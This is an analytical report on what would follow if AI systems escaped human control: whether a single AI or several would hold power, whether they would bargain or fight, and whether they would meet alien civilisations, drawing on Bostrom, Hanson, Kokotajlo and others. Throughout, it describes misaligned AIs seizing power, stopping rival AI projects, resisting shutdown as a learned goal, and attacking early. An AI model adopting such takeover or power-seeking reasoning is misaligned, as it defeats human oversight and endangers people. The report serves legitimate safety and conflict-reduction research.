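# How likely AI systems that escape human control are to face rival AIs or alien civilisations

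## What is being estimated, and why it matters

Most research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether people can keep such systems under control. A smaller literature covers what would follow if they could not, including whether the AI that ended up holding power would have anyone to bargain with. It might share the Earth with other AI systems that have different goals or, a very long time later, meet a civilisation from another galaxy. If neither happened, it would have everything within reach to itself.

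The answer matters for conflict-reduction work, meaning research or policy intended to make destructive conflict between powerful AI systems rarer or less harmful. Some of this work concerns AI that has already escaped human control. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a research agenda, proposes trying to influence the character of systems that might take power against our wishes, for instance by making them less inclined to frustrate others' aims out of spite, that is, for its own sake. This can improve such a system's dealings with equally powerful AIs or alien civilisations only if they exist.

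How an AI treats alien civilisations and rival AIs may still matter after humans have lost control of it. Forethought argues that some fraction of alien civilisations may hold values close to ours, so an AI that treats them well does some good by our lights. Trade with distant civilisations might also give the AI a reason to spare humanity. In its agenda, Forethought rates the case for rival AIs on Earth as weaker, though some of them might share a few human values or care somewhat about people.

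### Losing control, and to whom

Loss of control here means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer correct or stop them. Published definitions vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes AI systems that operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", and covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. Loss of control may involve one system or many, and may happen by accident or by someone's design. According to the document, current systems lack the capabilities to bring this about, and assessing the risk is more a matter of prediction than an empirical science.

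Definitions of loss of control differ on whether control can be regained. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for recovery, while other texts do not. They sort scenarios by severity and persistence, from mishaps that are easy to contain up to human extinction. Persistence matters more for bargaining, because an AI that people could switch off next month has not replaced them as the holder of power, however much harm it does in the meantime. An AI that had permanently entrenched itself would still have to deal with any rivals, even if it left humanity alive.

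A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers or humanity intended. A system can be misaligned and still under control, and Stix and colleagues point out that control could also fail because of a malfunction rather than a misaligned goal. The definition above excludes that case because a system with no goals of its own has nothing to bargain for.

The term singleton comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to fend off any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. The agency could be one machine, a democratic world republic, or a population of separate agents who had all come to hold the same basic values. An outcome is unipolar if one agency holds decisive power, and multipolar if several agencies with different goals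 hold it. A million copies of one AI, all working toward the same goal, therefore count as one party, while two programs with different goals count as two.

A singleton could form if one party gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate all rivals completely. Bostrom imagined an agency gaining such a lead through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and then using it to stop anyone else from catching up. Several AIs could also become one party by treaty, or by fighting until one remained. A world with five AIs in January might have one by December, with all the bargaining done in between, so a forecast of "one AI or several" means little without a date. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but a dangerous period with many rivals could come first.

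### Rivals on Earth and civilisations from elsewhere

Forethought lists the parties a misaligned AI might deal with. These include humans while they still have a fighting chance, but by definition that stage is over once control is lost. They also include aliens too distant for any signal to reach. An AI could "deal" with these aliens only by reasoning about what they would probably do, and could not fight them. The two parties that could do physical damage are other misaligned AIs on Earth and alien civilisations that the AI meets.

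Encounters with rival AIs and with alien civilisations would happen on very different timescales. A rival AI on Earth would come from a competing company or government, or from another project inside the same one. How soon it appears depends on the lag between the first AI reaching a given level of ability and the next rival reaching it, which could be days or years. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that a meeting with an alien civilisation is about 200 million to 2 billion years away, using a model that assumes fast-expanding civilisations exist.

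The timing of a meeting matters to anyone hoping to influence its outcome. Rival AIs on Earth would meet soon after their training, with whatever dispositions it had given them. A disposition instilled this decade would affect a meeting in the far future only if it lasted until then. Bostrom thought that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security might be stable forever. The philosopher Toby Ord is less sure, and warns in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that the values of a civilisation lasting billions of years might drift so far that one could say another civilisation had replaced it.

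Rivals would at least have something to bargain over. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, studied civilisations that spread through space to gather resources, and found that they limit each other's growth and form a boundary where their domains meet.

An AI could face both kinds of counterpart. One that defeats or absorbs every rival on Earth may still meet an alien civilisation, and so may one that never had a rival. Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows for this. Many singletons can exist at once if they are too far apart to affect one another, and a government of the whole Earth would not count as one if aliens were within reach.

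### How far anything from Earth could reach

Distance limits which AIs and civilisations can ever meet. The affectable universe is the region that something leaving Earth now could ever reach, even at the speed of light. Ord gives its radius as 16.5 billion light years, against 46.4 billion for the observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach us. The affectable universe so defined has about 4.5 percent of the observable universe's volume and contains some 20 billion galaxies.

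The limit exists because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. A beam of light sent out today will pass fewer new galaxies in each billion years than in the last, and the total distance it covers, measured on a map of the universe as it is now, is finite even over infinite time. Light that set out at the Big Bang could cover 62.9 billion light years on that map. It has covered 46.4 billion so far, and the remaining 16.5 billion is the limit for anything that leaves today. That limit shrinks by about one light year a year, which puts roughly three more galaxies out of reach each year. In about 150 billion years, nothing will be able to leave the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way and the few dozen galaxies bound to it by gravity.

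Ships travelling at half the speed of light could reach only half as far, which cuts the reachable volume to an eighth. Meetings can involve civilisations that start from well outside the affectable universe, because both sides travel. A civilisation setting out today from up to 33 billion light years away could arrive at places that ships from Earth could also reach. One that set out earlier could come from further away, up to a limit of 79.4 billion light years if it left at the Big Bang. An expedition that went beyond half the radius of the affectable universe, a little over 8 billion light years, could never send a message back to Earth, so an AI that spread that far would have to leave any negotiation to its outposts.

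These distances all depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord notes some evidence against that model. If the expansion turned out not to be accelerating, the limits might not hold, and more civilisations could eventually meet.

### Why capable agents might still fight

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict broadly, as any outcome between parties with partly opposed interests that could be improved for one of them without making another worse off. War usually fits this definition because it destroys resources that the parties could have divided. Unless one side values fighting for its own sake, some deal should exist that both prefer to war, which raises the question of why intelligent agents would fail to reach it.

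Private information is one reason two AIs might fight even when a deal would suit both better. Suppose they dispute resources worth 100, and a war would do 10 in damage to each. The first AI has a hidden arsenal, and its chance of winning is 80 percent if the arsenal is strong and 50 percent if it is weak. The second AI thinks the two equally likely and can make one final offer. A strong opponent expects 70 from fighting (80 less the 10 in damage) and a weak one expects 40. If the second AI offers 71, either opponent will accept, and it keeps 29. If it offers 41, a weak opponent will accept, leaving it 59, but a strong one will fight, leaving it an expected 10. The average is 34.5, so the second AI does better to offer 41. If the opponent happens to be strong, war follows, with expected results of 70 and 10, although both would have done better with a split of 75 to 25. The strong AI cannot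 prove its strength by announcing it, since a weak one would make the same announcement, and a demonstration might teach the other side how to defeat the weapons.

Even if two AIs hide nothing from each other, they need an agreement that both will keep. If one is growing faster, it will later be able to break its promise to share, so the slower one may prefer to attack while it still has a chance. Threats are also dangerous. An AI that commits to doing harm unless the other gives way loses nothing if the threat works, but if the other has committed never to give way, the harm happens and nobody gains. Similarly, if two AIs each commit to taking 60% of the same resources, they can't both succeed, and the resulting conflict can leave both worse off.

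Hammond and colleagues name uncertainty and the inability to commit as two widely recognised causes of costly conflict. AI systems may have remedies that people lack, since they might inspect one another's code or bind themselves in ways the other side can check. Hammond and colleagues say that many of the results on such mechanisms are still theoretical. Forethought describes another remedy, in which an AI adopts an extra "surrogate" goal so that anyone wishing to threaten it targets that goal, and a threat carried out does less damage to what the AI originally valued. Experiments offer little guidance so far. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues in which language models managed fisheries, pastures and other shared resources, and even the best model kept the resource from collapse in only 54 percent of runs. Those models are now old, and sharing a simulated fishery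 is very different from competing for control of the planet.

### The chain of probabilities

For a misaligned AI to end up in a ruinous conflict with an equal, four things have to go a certain way. People lose control. The AI then has a counterpart. The two are in a position to bargain, which they may not be if one is strong enough to take what it wants without asking. Finally, the bargaining fails destructively. Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, and the chance of the whole sequence is their product:

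P(loss of control) × P(counterpart, given loss of control) × P(bargaining, given both) × P(destructive failure, given all three)

If each of the four steps had a probability of one half, a figure chosen only to show the arithmetic, the probability of the whole sequence would be one in sixteen. Conflict-reduction work aimed at this sequence would then have one-sixteenth of the expected value it would have if the sequence were certain to occur.

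The chain has to be worked through twice, once for rivals on Earth and once for civilisations from elsewhere. The two probabilities can add up to more than one, because an AI system could meet both. If each probability were one half and the two meetings were independent, the chance of at least one would be three in four. The meetings are probably not quite independent, since a war on Earth that left no one able to travel into space would make a later meeting with an alien civilisation less likely.

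The probability of a counterpart also depends on how people lost control. If one system broke out of a laboratory, the natural first guess is a lone AI. Several AIs would be in place from the start if institutions had gradually handed over their decisions to many systems from many suppliers. Anyone who estimates the chance of "one AI or several" is therefore averaging over such routes, often without listing them. The estimate takes loss of control as given, so even someone who thinks that loss very unlikely can have a view on what would follow.

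## Published probabilities of one AI or several after loss of control

No survey seems to have asked experts directly whether one AI or several would hold power once people had lost control. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) came closest in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, where they asked AI safety and governance researchers which routes to catastrophe they found most likely. Some routes involve a single AI and others many, so the answers roughly indicate how many AIs the respondents expected.

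### A poll of AI safety researchers

Clarke and colleagues sent their questions in August 2020 to 135 people, most of them at organisations that study AI risk or AI policy, and received 75 responses. Earlier surveys had covered the broader question of how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls one from 2012 to 2014 in which people in speculative fields like the philosophy of AI put the chance at around 20 percent, and technical AI researchers at around 7 percent. Clarke and colleagues instead asked what form the catastrophe would take, assuming it happened.

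Respondents estimated the probability of five scenarios, plus a catch-all for any others. In the first, named after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a single AI hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. The next two came from *What Failure Looks Like*, an essay by the researcher Paul Christiano. In one, many AIs pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, so humanity permanently loses some of its influence. In the other, training accidentally produces several AIs that seek influence, and humanity goes extinct or permanently loses all its influence. The last two were a human war that AI makes worse and deliberate misuse of AI.

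The median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each named scenario and 20 percent for the catch-all. Individuals disagreed a good deal. For the single-AI scenario, a quarter of respondents answered 5 percent or less, a quarter answered 20 percent or more, and at least one answered 70 percent or more. Clarke and colleagues compare this spread with a case in which respondents split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option. Answers would then differ from the mean by about 28 percentage points on average, whereas the actual average was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the scenario. Respondents gave their own confidence a median rating of 2, on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as sure as they would be of the odds for a fair die).

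These answers imply a probability that an AI takeover would involve a single AI, although nobody gave one. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) reports mean estimates from the fuller results of 16 percent for the single AI, 16 percent for the influence-seeking AIs and 18 percent for the AIs with measurable goals. These add up to 50 percent, so the single AI's share is 16/50, or 32 percent. But the scenario about measurable goals, in which humans lose only *some* influence, may fall short of loss of control. Without it, the single AI's share is 16/32, or half.

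The catch-all, with a mean of 25 percent, widens the range further. The single AI's share of all takeovers would be 55 percent (41 points of 75) if every scenario in the catch-all were a takeover by one AI, and 21 percent (16 of 75) if every one involved several AIs.

That range describes only how AIs take power, and the number of AIs in power could change afterwards. In 2023 a commenter, Maxime Riché, used the survey's figures to estimate that work on cooperation was about half as important as work on the hard version of AI alignment. Clarke warned in reply against drawing much from the survey, because the respondents were very uncertain and the scenarios overlapped. Both objections apply equally to the 32 percent.

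The answers are also more than six years old, and 69 percent of the researchers who responded said they had already lowered their estimate for the single-AI scenario since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues caution that these researchers did not necessarily come to find the scenario less plausible in itself, and may instead have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first.

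### Seven takeover scenarios compared

Clarke and Martin sort seven of the best-known takeover scenarios by speed, by the number of AIs that take over, and by where the bad goals come from. They define a takeover as AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards making the most consequential decisions about the future. They call a scenario fast if AI abilities jump well beyond what past progress would suggest.

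Developers may train a system toward the wrong target, such as fewer *reported* crimes when they want fewer crimes, which is called outer misalignment. The system may also pick up a different goal during training, such as avoiding being switched off, whatever target the developers chose, which is called inner misalignment.

| Scenario | Speed | AIs that take over | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
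| Brain in a box | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Fast | Several | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Production web | Slow | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Slow | Many | Inner |
| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | Slow | One | Outer or inner |

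Five of the seven scenarios discussed by Clarke and Martin involve more than one AI. This count reflects which stories people have chosen to write, so it isn't evidence that several AIs are more likely than one. Clarke and Martin give no probabilities for the scenarios.

The "flash economy", a scenario by the researcher Andrew Critch, shows how several AIs might survive alongside each other. A breakthrough lets a number of systems become superintelligent within months, which is slow enough for the new abilities to spread between them. They avoid fighting by agreeing to divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors. Humans die out as the machine economy uses up their water, farmland and air.

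In forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's "soft takeoff" scenario, many misaligned AIs work across the economy until one acquires more computing hardware, improves itself faster than the others and eventually defeats all opposition.

In notes posted with the taxonomy, Clarke and Martin say the likelihood of that second story is hard to assess. If AI made a year of research worth a hundred years at today's pace, a company one year ahead might have the equivalent of a century's lead, which would seem decisive. But if everything else sped up equally, including the spread of ideas to competitors, a one-year lead would be as hard to get as a hundred-year lead is now. They expect the truth to lie somewhere in between, with faster progress making a single winner more likely by an unknown amount.

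It is also unclear how large a lead a project would need to beat everyone else. Economic reasoning suggests that it would first need a substantial share of the world's resources. But Hitler commanded a tiny share in 1920 and controlled much of Europe twenty years later.

Clarke and Martin list two other variables directly relevant to conflict, how similar the AIs are and whether they coordinate or fight, but leave both out of their comparison.

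### Forecasts and personal estimates

Metaculus, a website that pools users' predictions, has questions on whether AI will cause a global catastrophe and how bad it would be. Neither Metaculus nor similar sites appear to have a question on how many AIs would hold power if humans lost control of AI. Mathematical models of an AI's attack on its rivals do yield probabilities, but these depend on the delays that the modeller assumes.

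No numerical estimate by a named researcher from 2025 or 2026 has turned up either. Kokotajlo came close to giving one in September 2025, when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him for the podcast episode *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*. By then he had left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. He worried that a handful of superintelligent systems could end up controlling everything. He reasoned that if one to five companies each had one to three leading AIs, and each AI ran as a million copies, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Taken literally, his ranges allow for one to fifteen minds. In the AI 2027 scenario, which he wrote with colleagues, two misaligned AIs make a deal.

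Kokotajlo had given a numerical probability four years earlier in the comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), while debating Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50 but less than 90 percent likely that one AI, or one group of copies, would be far enough ahead of the rest during the critical period, or that the AIs that mattered would have values and worldviews similar enough to rule out any serious failure to cooperate. This was a personal judgement without any calculation, and it did not assume loss of control.

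Daniel Kokotajlo based his estimate on how fast he expected AI to advance and how similar he expected AI systems to be. He also thought that a small force could defeat a much larger one whose members distrusted each other, as he had argued at length in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). The Spanish conquistadors fought among themselves during their conquests and still won, largely by getting local warriors who far outnumbered them to fight on their side.

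Kokotajlo argued for a single winner, but in his scenario two AIs fight a war first. The United States and China each have a misaligned AI, and each AI persuades the people around it that the other is worse. The two fight through their host countries until one AI or coalition wins.

Tomasik expected several AIs but gave no probability. He argued that if one country's AI began improving itself rapidly, other countries would see that they were losing power and intervene, with nuclear threats if necessary. He thought developers might also train AIs with different values to watch one another, just as dictators have rival security services watch one another. He did not recommend this, because in his view several AIs with different values might come into conflict, and so were more likely than a single AI to cause suffering on a vast scale.

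### What counts as several

Tomasik and Kokotajlo disagreed partly because they defined "several AIs" differently. Tomasik counted AIs as several if their values differed in more than trivial ways, unless they merged into a single agent with compromise goals. Kokotajlo thought people care about the distinction because they worry about conflict, so he would count AIs as several only where serious conflict was a real possibility. He then agreed that several AIs were more likely than not on Tomasik's definition.

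One forecaster put the chance of "several" above 50 percent under one definition and between 10 and 50 percent under the other, although his view of what would happen had not changed. Readers therefore need to know which definition a quoted probability uses.

Tomasik acknowledged that his definition was not clear-cut. The United States is one actor in world affairs but also 330 million people who disagree, and a single person can have conflicting impulses. AIs with somewhat different values might set up a common government that acted as one. He added that we are more likely to call a group many agents when its members might fight, a criterion similar to Kokotajlo's definition.

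### Would AIs built alike want the same things?

The two definitions give the same answer if the AIs share one set of values. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has argued that AIs will probably be very similar to one another, mostly for economic reasons. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies instead of training a new model for each job. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to license that model than to build a rival. A government that insists on having its own will probably copy the method that worked, because a failed training run would be expensive. Developers will then use the first advanced AI to help build its successors, which may pass on whatever goals it has. By the time smaller and more reckless developers catch up with that first AI, the leading systems will be well ahead.

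Hubinger concluded that all the advanced AIs would be aligned or misaligned to about the same degree, and that they would cooperate easily. Disasters caused by failed bargaining between AIs would then be unlikely. He did not think this required a single AI, since many organisations could each run nearly identical systems.

Tomasik doubted that building AIs alike would be enough to give them the same values. Small differences in training data, or in the random choices made during training, might produce AIs with noticeably different values. Humans are almost clones of one another and learn in much the same way from fairly similar experiences, yet they still disagree about what matters.

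One critic of Hubinger raised the related problem that developers might use the same basic method everywhere but fine-tune each model (train it further for a particular use) in very different ways. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does and leaves its underlying goals unchanged.

The critic also asked why misaligned AIs should all have the *same* wrong goals. This matters after a loss of control because two equally misaligned AIs can have incompatible goals. Training AIs by the same method makes them more likely to share a mistake, but if the mistake depends on accidents of training, it could differ between training runs.

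Even perfect copies of an AI might fight if each wanted something for itself, such as to be in charge of a data centre. They would have the same values in one sense but still be rivals, as two equally selfish people are. Hubinger accepted that AIs might have such preferences, at least when they served human users who had them. He expected conflicts between these AIs to be much less dangerous than conflicts between an aligned AI and a misaligned one, a pairing he thought would never arise.

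### Counting copies and models

Suppose that in one world, a company has lost control of a thousand copies of a single model, and in another, two companies have each lost control of one model. Counting running programs gives a thousand AIs in the first world and two in the second. The two definitions give quite different numbers.

| Who has escaped | Tomasik: different values | Kokotajlo: serious conflict possible |
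|---|---|---|
| A thousand copies, all working for one shared goal | One | One |
| A thousand copies, each wanting power for itself and able to fight for it | A thousand | Up to a thousand, depending on alliances |
| Two models with different values and a dependable peace | Two, unless they merge | One |
| Two models with different values that might go to war | Two | Two |

In the second row, "power for me" counts as a different goal for each copy. Someone who counted it as one shared value would write "one" under Tomasik's definition, even though the copies could be at war.

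Estimating the chance of conflict requires using one definition of "several" throughout. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30 percent chance of a single AI, a 50 percent chance of two AIs with different values that reliably stay at peace, and a 20 percent chance of two that might go to war. The chance of "several" is then 70 percent by Tomasik's definition and 20 percent by Kokotajlo's. Both figures are consistent with what Kokotajlo said in 2021.

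Now suppose that a quarter of the cases in which war is possible end in a ruinous war. The overall chance of ruin is then a quarter of 20 percent, or 5 percent. Tomasik's definition gives the same result, because only one in fourteen of his cases of "several" ends in ruin, and a fourteenth of 70 percent is 5 percent. But multiplying Tomasik's 70 percent by another author's one-quarter would give 17.5 percent, 3.5 times the correct figure.

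## The argument that the first superintelligent AI would stop all later ones

The best-known reason for expecting a single AI is that the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in almost every field, would keep anyone from building a second. Bostrom made the case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued for its most disputed step six years earlier. The argument has four premises:

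1. An AI with far-reaching goals has a reason to prevent rivals.
2. One such AI reaches the critical level of ability before any other.
3. It then improves itself, and its lead widens.
4. The wider lead is enough to stop the other projects before they catch up.

If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, a figure chosen only for illustration, there would be a 41 percent chance that all four were true. Even if one were false, several AIs could still become one later.

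The same reasoning applies to an AI that its developers still control, because they could order it to hold everyone else back. This report is concerned with the case where the leading AI has escaped.

### Why it would want no rivals

A second superintelligence with different goals would compete with the first for energy, hardware and land, and might one day be strong enough to attack it. Many writers have argued that power, resources and survival are useful for almost any goal an AI could have (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

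According to *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a summary for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom thought a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage would be more likely to use it than a group of people would. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, lists the restraints on people that Bostrom had in mind: they may see little value in having ever more, follow rules that forbid using such an advantage, doubt that they would win, or fail to coordinate.

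A member of Grace's reading group who posted as Larks described a gamble with equal chances of ruling the world and being destroyed. The United States would probably have refused it in the 1940s, but an AI might accept. Suppose the AI values resources in proportion to their amount and expects to hold a tenth of them if it keeps the peace. The gamble is then worth five times as much to it as peace. If its rivals offered it more than half of the resources without a fight, it would do better to accept.

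Wu objects that if an AI has several goals, taking over the world might not be the best way to serve them all. But preventing rivals may require less than that. Sebastian Hagen, another member of the reading group, pointed out that a leading AI could let others exist as long as it limited how powerful they became, which would still leave the world unipolar.

### How a short lead becomes a large one

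The first AI's advantage depends on how far its project is ahead of the next one and on the speed of the takeoff, the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. Grace reports that Bostrom's historical examples suggested leading technology projects are usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Bostrom argued that the same lead would produce a bigger gap in ability if the takeoff were faster.

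The arithmetic is simple if the second project follows the same path as the first. With a lag of L, it is always where the leader was L ago. If ability doubles every d, the leader has doubled L/d times since then, so it is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

An AI with a three-month lead is ahead by a factor of about 1.2 if ability doubles once a year, 8 if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 if it doubles every week, which allows 13 doublings.

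Yudkowsky predicted a fast, local increase in AI ability over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The prediction comes from his own summary of his position, quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of his debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He expected one AI to end up far smarter than anything else around, and to be able to produce technology soon afterwards that would take people decades. At such speeds even a short lag matters. If ability doubled every day, a project one week behind would trail by a factor of 128.

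More recent versions of the argument often start with a company or country that automates its AI research. In a scenario from IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a small lead then grows rapidly. The leader uses it to interfere with its adversaries' AI development and gain an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this feedback loop are arguably already visible, because AI engineering now relies so much on AI coding agents.

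The formula assumes that rapid growth lasts at least as long as the lag. Suppose two projects start with the same ability, and neither improves until it takes off. The leader doubles its ability every week for four weeks and then stops improving, which leaves it 16 times as capable as the second project. If the second project takes off three months after the leader did and grows in the same way, the leader keeps its full advantage for about nine weeks and loses it over the next four. Wu argues that diminishing returns could let slower projects catch up like this.

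The formula also does not specify what the leader can do with its advantage. Ability has no agreed unit, and an AI that does research eight times as fast does not necessarily have eight times the chance of winning a war.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated these questions on a blog in 2008. Hanson expected the AI revolution to be gradual, like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He thought many people would improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention would give others something to build on, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to railways. If innovations keep spreading this way, the leader's discoveries also speed up its competitors.

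Hanson later described the view he doubted in his book *The Age of Em* (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016). In this scenario, a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI software, which quickly leads it to several related ones. Soon the team and its AI are better than the rest of the world combined at either innovation or theft. On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson responded to Bostrom's book by asking how this could plausibly happen when the rest of the world was already innovating as hard as it could.

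In 2023 he put the probability of such a scenario at "much less than one percent", as quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears*. He argued that technologies rarely advance in big jumps, rarely improve all abilities at once, and, if they are powerful, rarely stay secret within one project for long. A technology that did all three would be rarer still. For example, if one technology in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in a thousand would meet all three.

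But his figure also depends on other assumptions, including that the AI becomes an agent, that its goals change radically as it grows, and that its owners fail to notice, so it is mostly an estimate of how likely people are to lose control in this particular way. Someone could accept it and still think a single AI would be likely once control was lost.

Hanson's point about small teams is weaker against the newer scenarios, in which the leader may be a huge company or a state, but his point about the spread of ideas still applies. Bostrom answered that even a project watching the leader closely might need months to switch to the better approach. Larks asked why a government that had obtained the leader's code could not just run it. Daniel Filan, another commenter, replied that the government might take a while to accept that its own method was losing, and that the code might not suit its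 hardware. If ability doubled every week, a delay of a few months would leave the government thousands of times behind. A stolen copy might also share the leader's goals, in which case it would not count as a rival here.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, the institute's president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. That conclusion alone does not establish how many AIs would then hold power. In a review titled *More Was Possible*, Collier found the book less coherent than the pair's earlier writing and complained of "premises that aren't fully explained".

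### Could a slow takeoff also produce one winner?

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one side could gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a sudden jump. He imagined a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a 30-year technological lead was probably enough to dominate competitors during and after the Industrial Revolution. If the required lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough during the AI takeoff. Leads of that size are fairly common, so a company might well start with one and keep it for a few years.

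He withdrew the argument in January 2021. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explained that, in measuring a lead, he had confused the number of ideas only the leader has with the time its competitors would need to catch up.

Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents the case where every project keeps its ideas to itself. If instead only 10 percent of the leader's new ideas come from its own work and the rest come from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind provided most of the acceleration for both cars. The distance between them then grows a little, but the gap in time becomes much shorter.

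The same distinction determines whether the three-month lag in the earlier example produces a large advantage. The factor of 8,000 assumes that the lag stays at three months while the doubling time falls to a week. If public discoveries speed up both projects together, the leader stays a quarter of a doubling ahead. When ability doubles every week, it is still only 1.2 times as capable as its rival, and its lead has shrunk to less than two days. Most real cases would fall between the two, depending on how much of its progress the leader makes alone and can keep secret.

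Kokotajlo still thought a single winner was possible. He thought that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one corporation to win. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up less than AI research, which would make secrets easier to keep. He argued that a company could gain control of a government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery", without having to defeat it in war. He usually imagined that AIs had already taken over the company.

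Later in 2021, after withdrawing this argument, Kokotajlo gave the estimate of 50 to 90 percent described in the previous section.

### How large a lead would be enough?

In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, Christiano estimated that a small group with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. That would give it the equivalent of 10 trillion dollars, still a modest fraction of the world's output. A thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a 10,000-fold jump conceivable but unlikely.

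A larger project needs a smaller gain. A project that already spent 100 billion dollars would only need to become 100 times as productive to reach the same 10 trillion.

Christiano also considered a sudden change in which kinds of resources are valuable. If AI research became the most valuable activity in the world almost overnight, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent. He thought this was not too likely either, because the change would have to take other people by surprise.

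Economic size may be the wrong measure. Sotala (2016) argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff* that a fairly small edge in one crucial ability could be enough if attack is easier than defence, because defenders have to stop every attack and only one needs to succeed. An AI might therefore take over without being much more intelligent than people in general. It would still need to survive afterwards, which is a problem if it relies on people to run the power stations. Sotala adds that an AI in immediate danger of destruction might attack anyway.

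Sotala points out that an AI may be able to use weapons that harm people but not itself. A rival AI might be just as hard to harm, so the first AI's best opportunity would come before any rival existed, when it would only have to find and stop the people trying to build one. Bostrom allowed that a small team might be able to build a superintelligence, in which case the first one would have many more places to search. Grace notes that projects designed to be secret from the outset could also be hard to trace.

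Better technology does not always bring dominance. Wu gives the example of nuclear weapons. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, but even then it did not gain control of the world. Competitors need only find a way to resist, which usually takes less time than achieving dominance. The comparison is imperfect because the United States chose not to use its monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. Members of Grace's group disagreed about whether such an attack would have worked.

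International relations experts disagree about whether a state with superintelligence could overcome a nuclear-armed opponent. Some worry that it could find and destroy the opponent's submarines and missile launchers, or build a perfect missile defence. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. An escaped AI may be less vulnerable to espionage than a government, since it would have no disloyal employees.

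### Catastrophe without dominance

An AI might do enormous damage without being able to stop its rivals. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) defines a "major strategic advantage" as enough power to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning serious global harm with at least ten million deaths. This takes much less power than complete domination of the world.

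An AI that expected to be the only one could wait until it was sure of winning. Sotala argues that competition takes away this option. If two AIs could each take over given enough preparation, each risks being beaten by the other while it prepares. One might attack with only a slim chance of success because waiting would make its chances worse. Another might try only to gain enough independence to resist a takeover by a stronger AI.

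Sotala imagines a world in which many developers build misaligned AIs of moderate ability. Each AI acts before it is ready because it suspects that a more capable one exists elsewhere. Several do catastrophic damage before people contain them. No AI ends up in charge, but the damage may disrupt institutions so much that the next AI to escape control does even more harm.

### Which premises the critics reject

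Hanson denies that self-improvement would put one project far ahead of the rest of the world. Kokotajlo also came to doubt this in the case of slow takeoffs where most progress is public. Christiano thinks a small group is unlikely to make a large enough jump to overpower everyone else, and Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would be enough to overpower a nuclear-armed state. Wu questions whether an AI would necessarily want to take over and, if it did, whether its lead would be large enough or last long enough.

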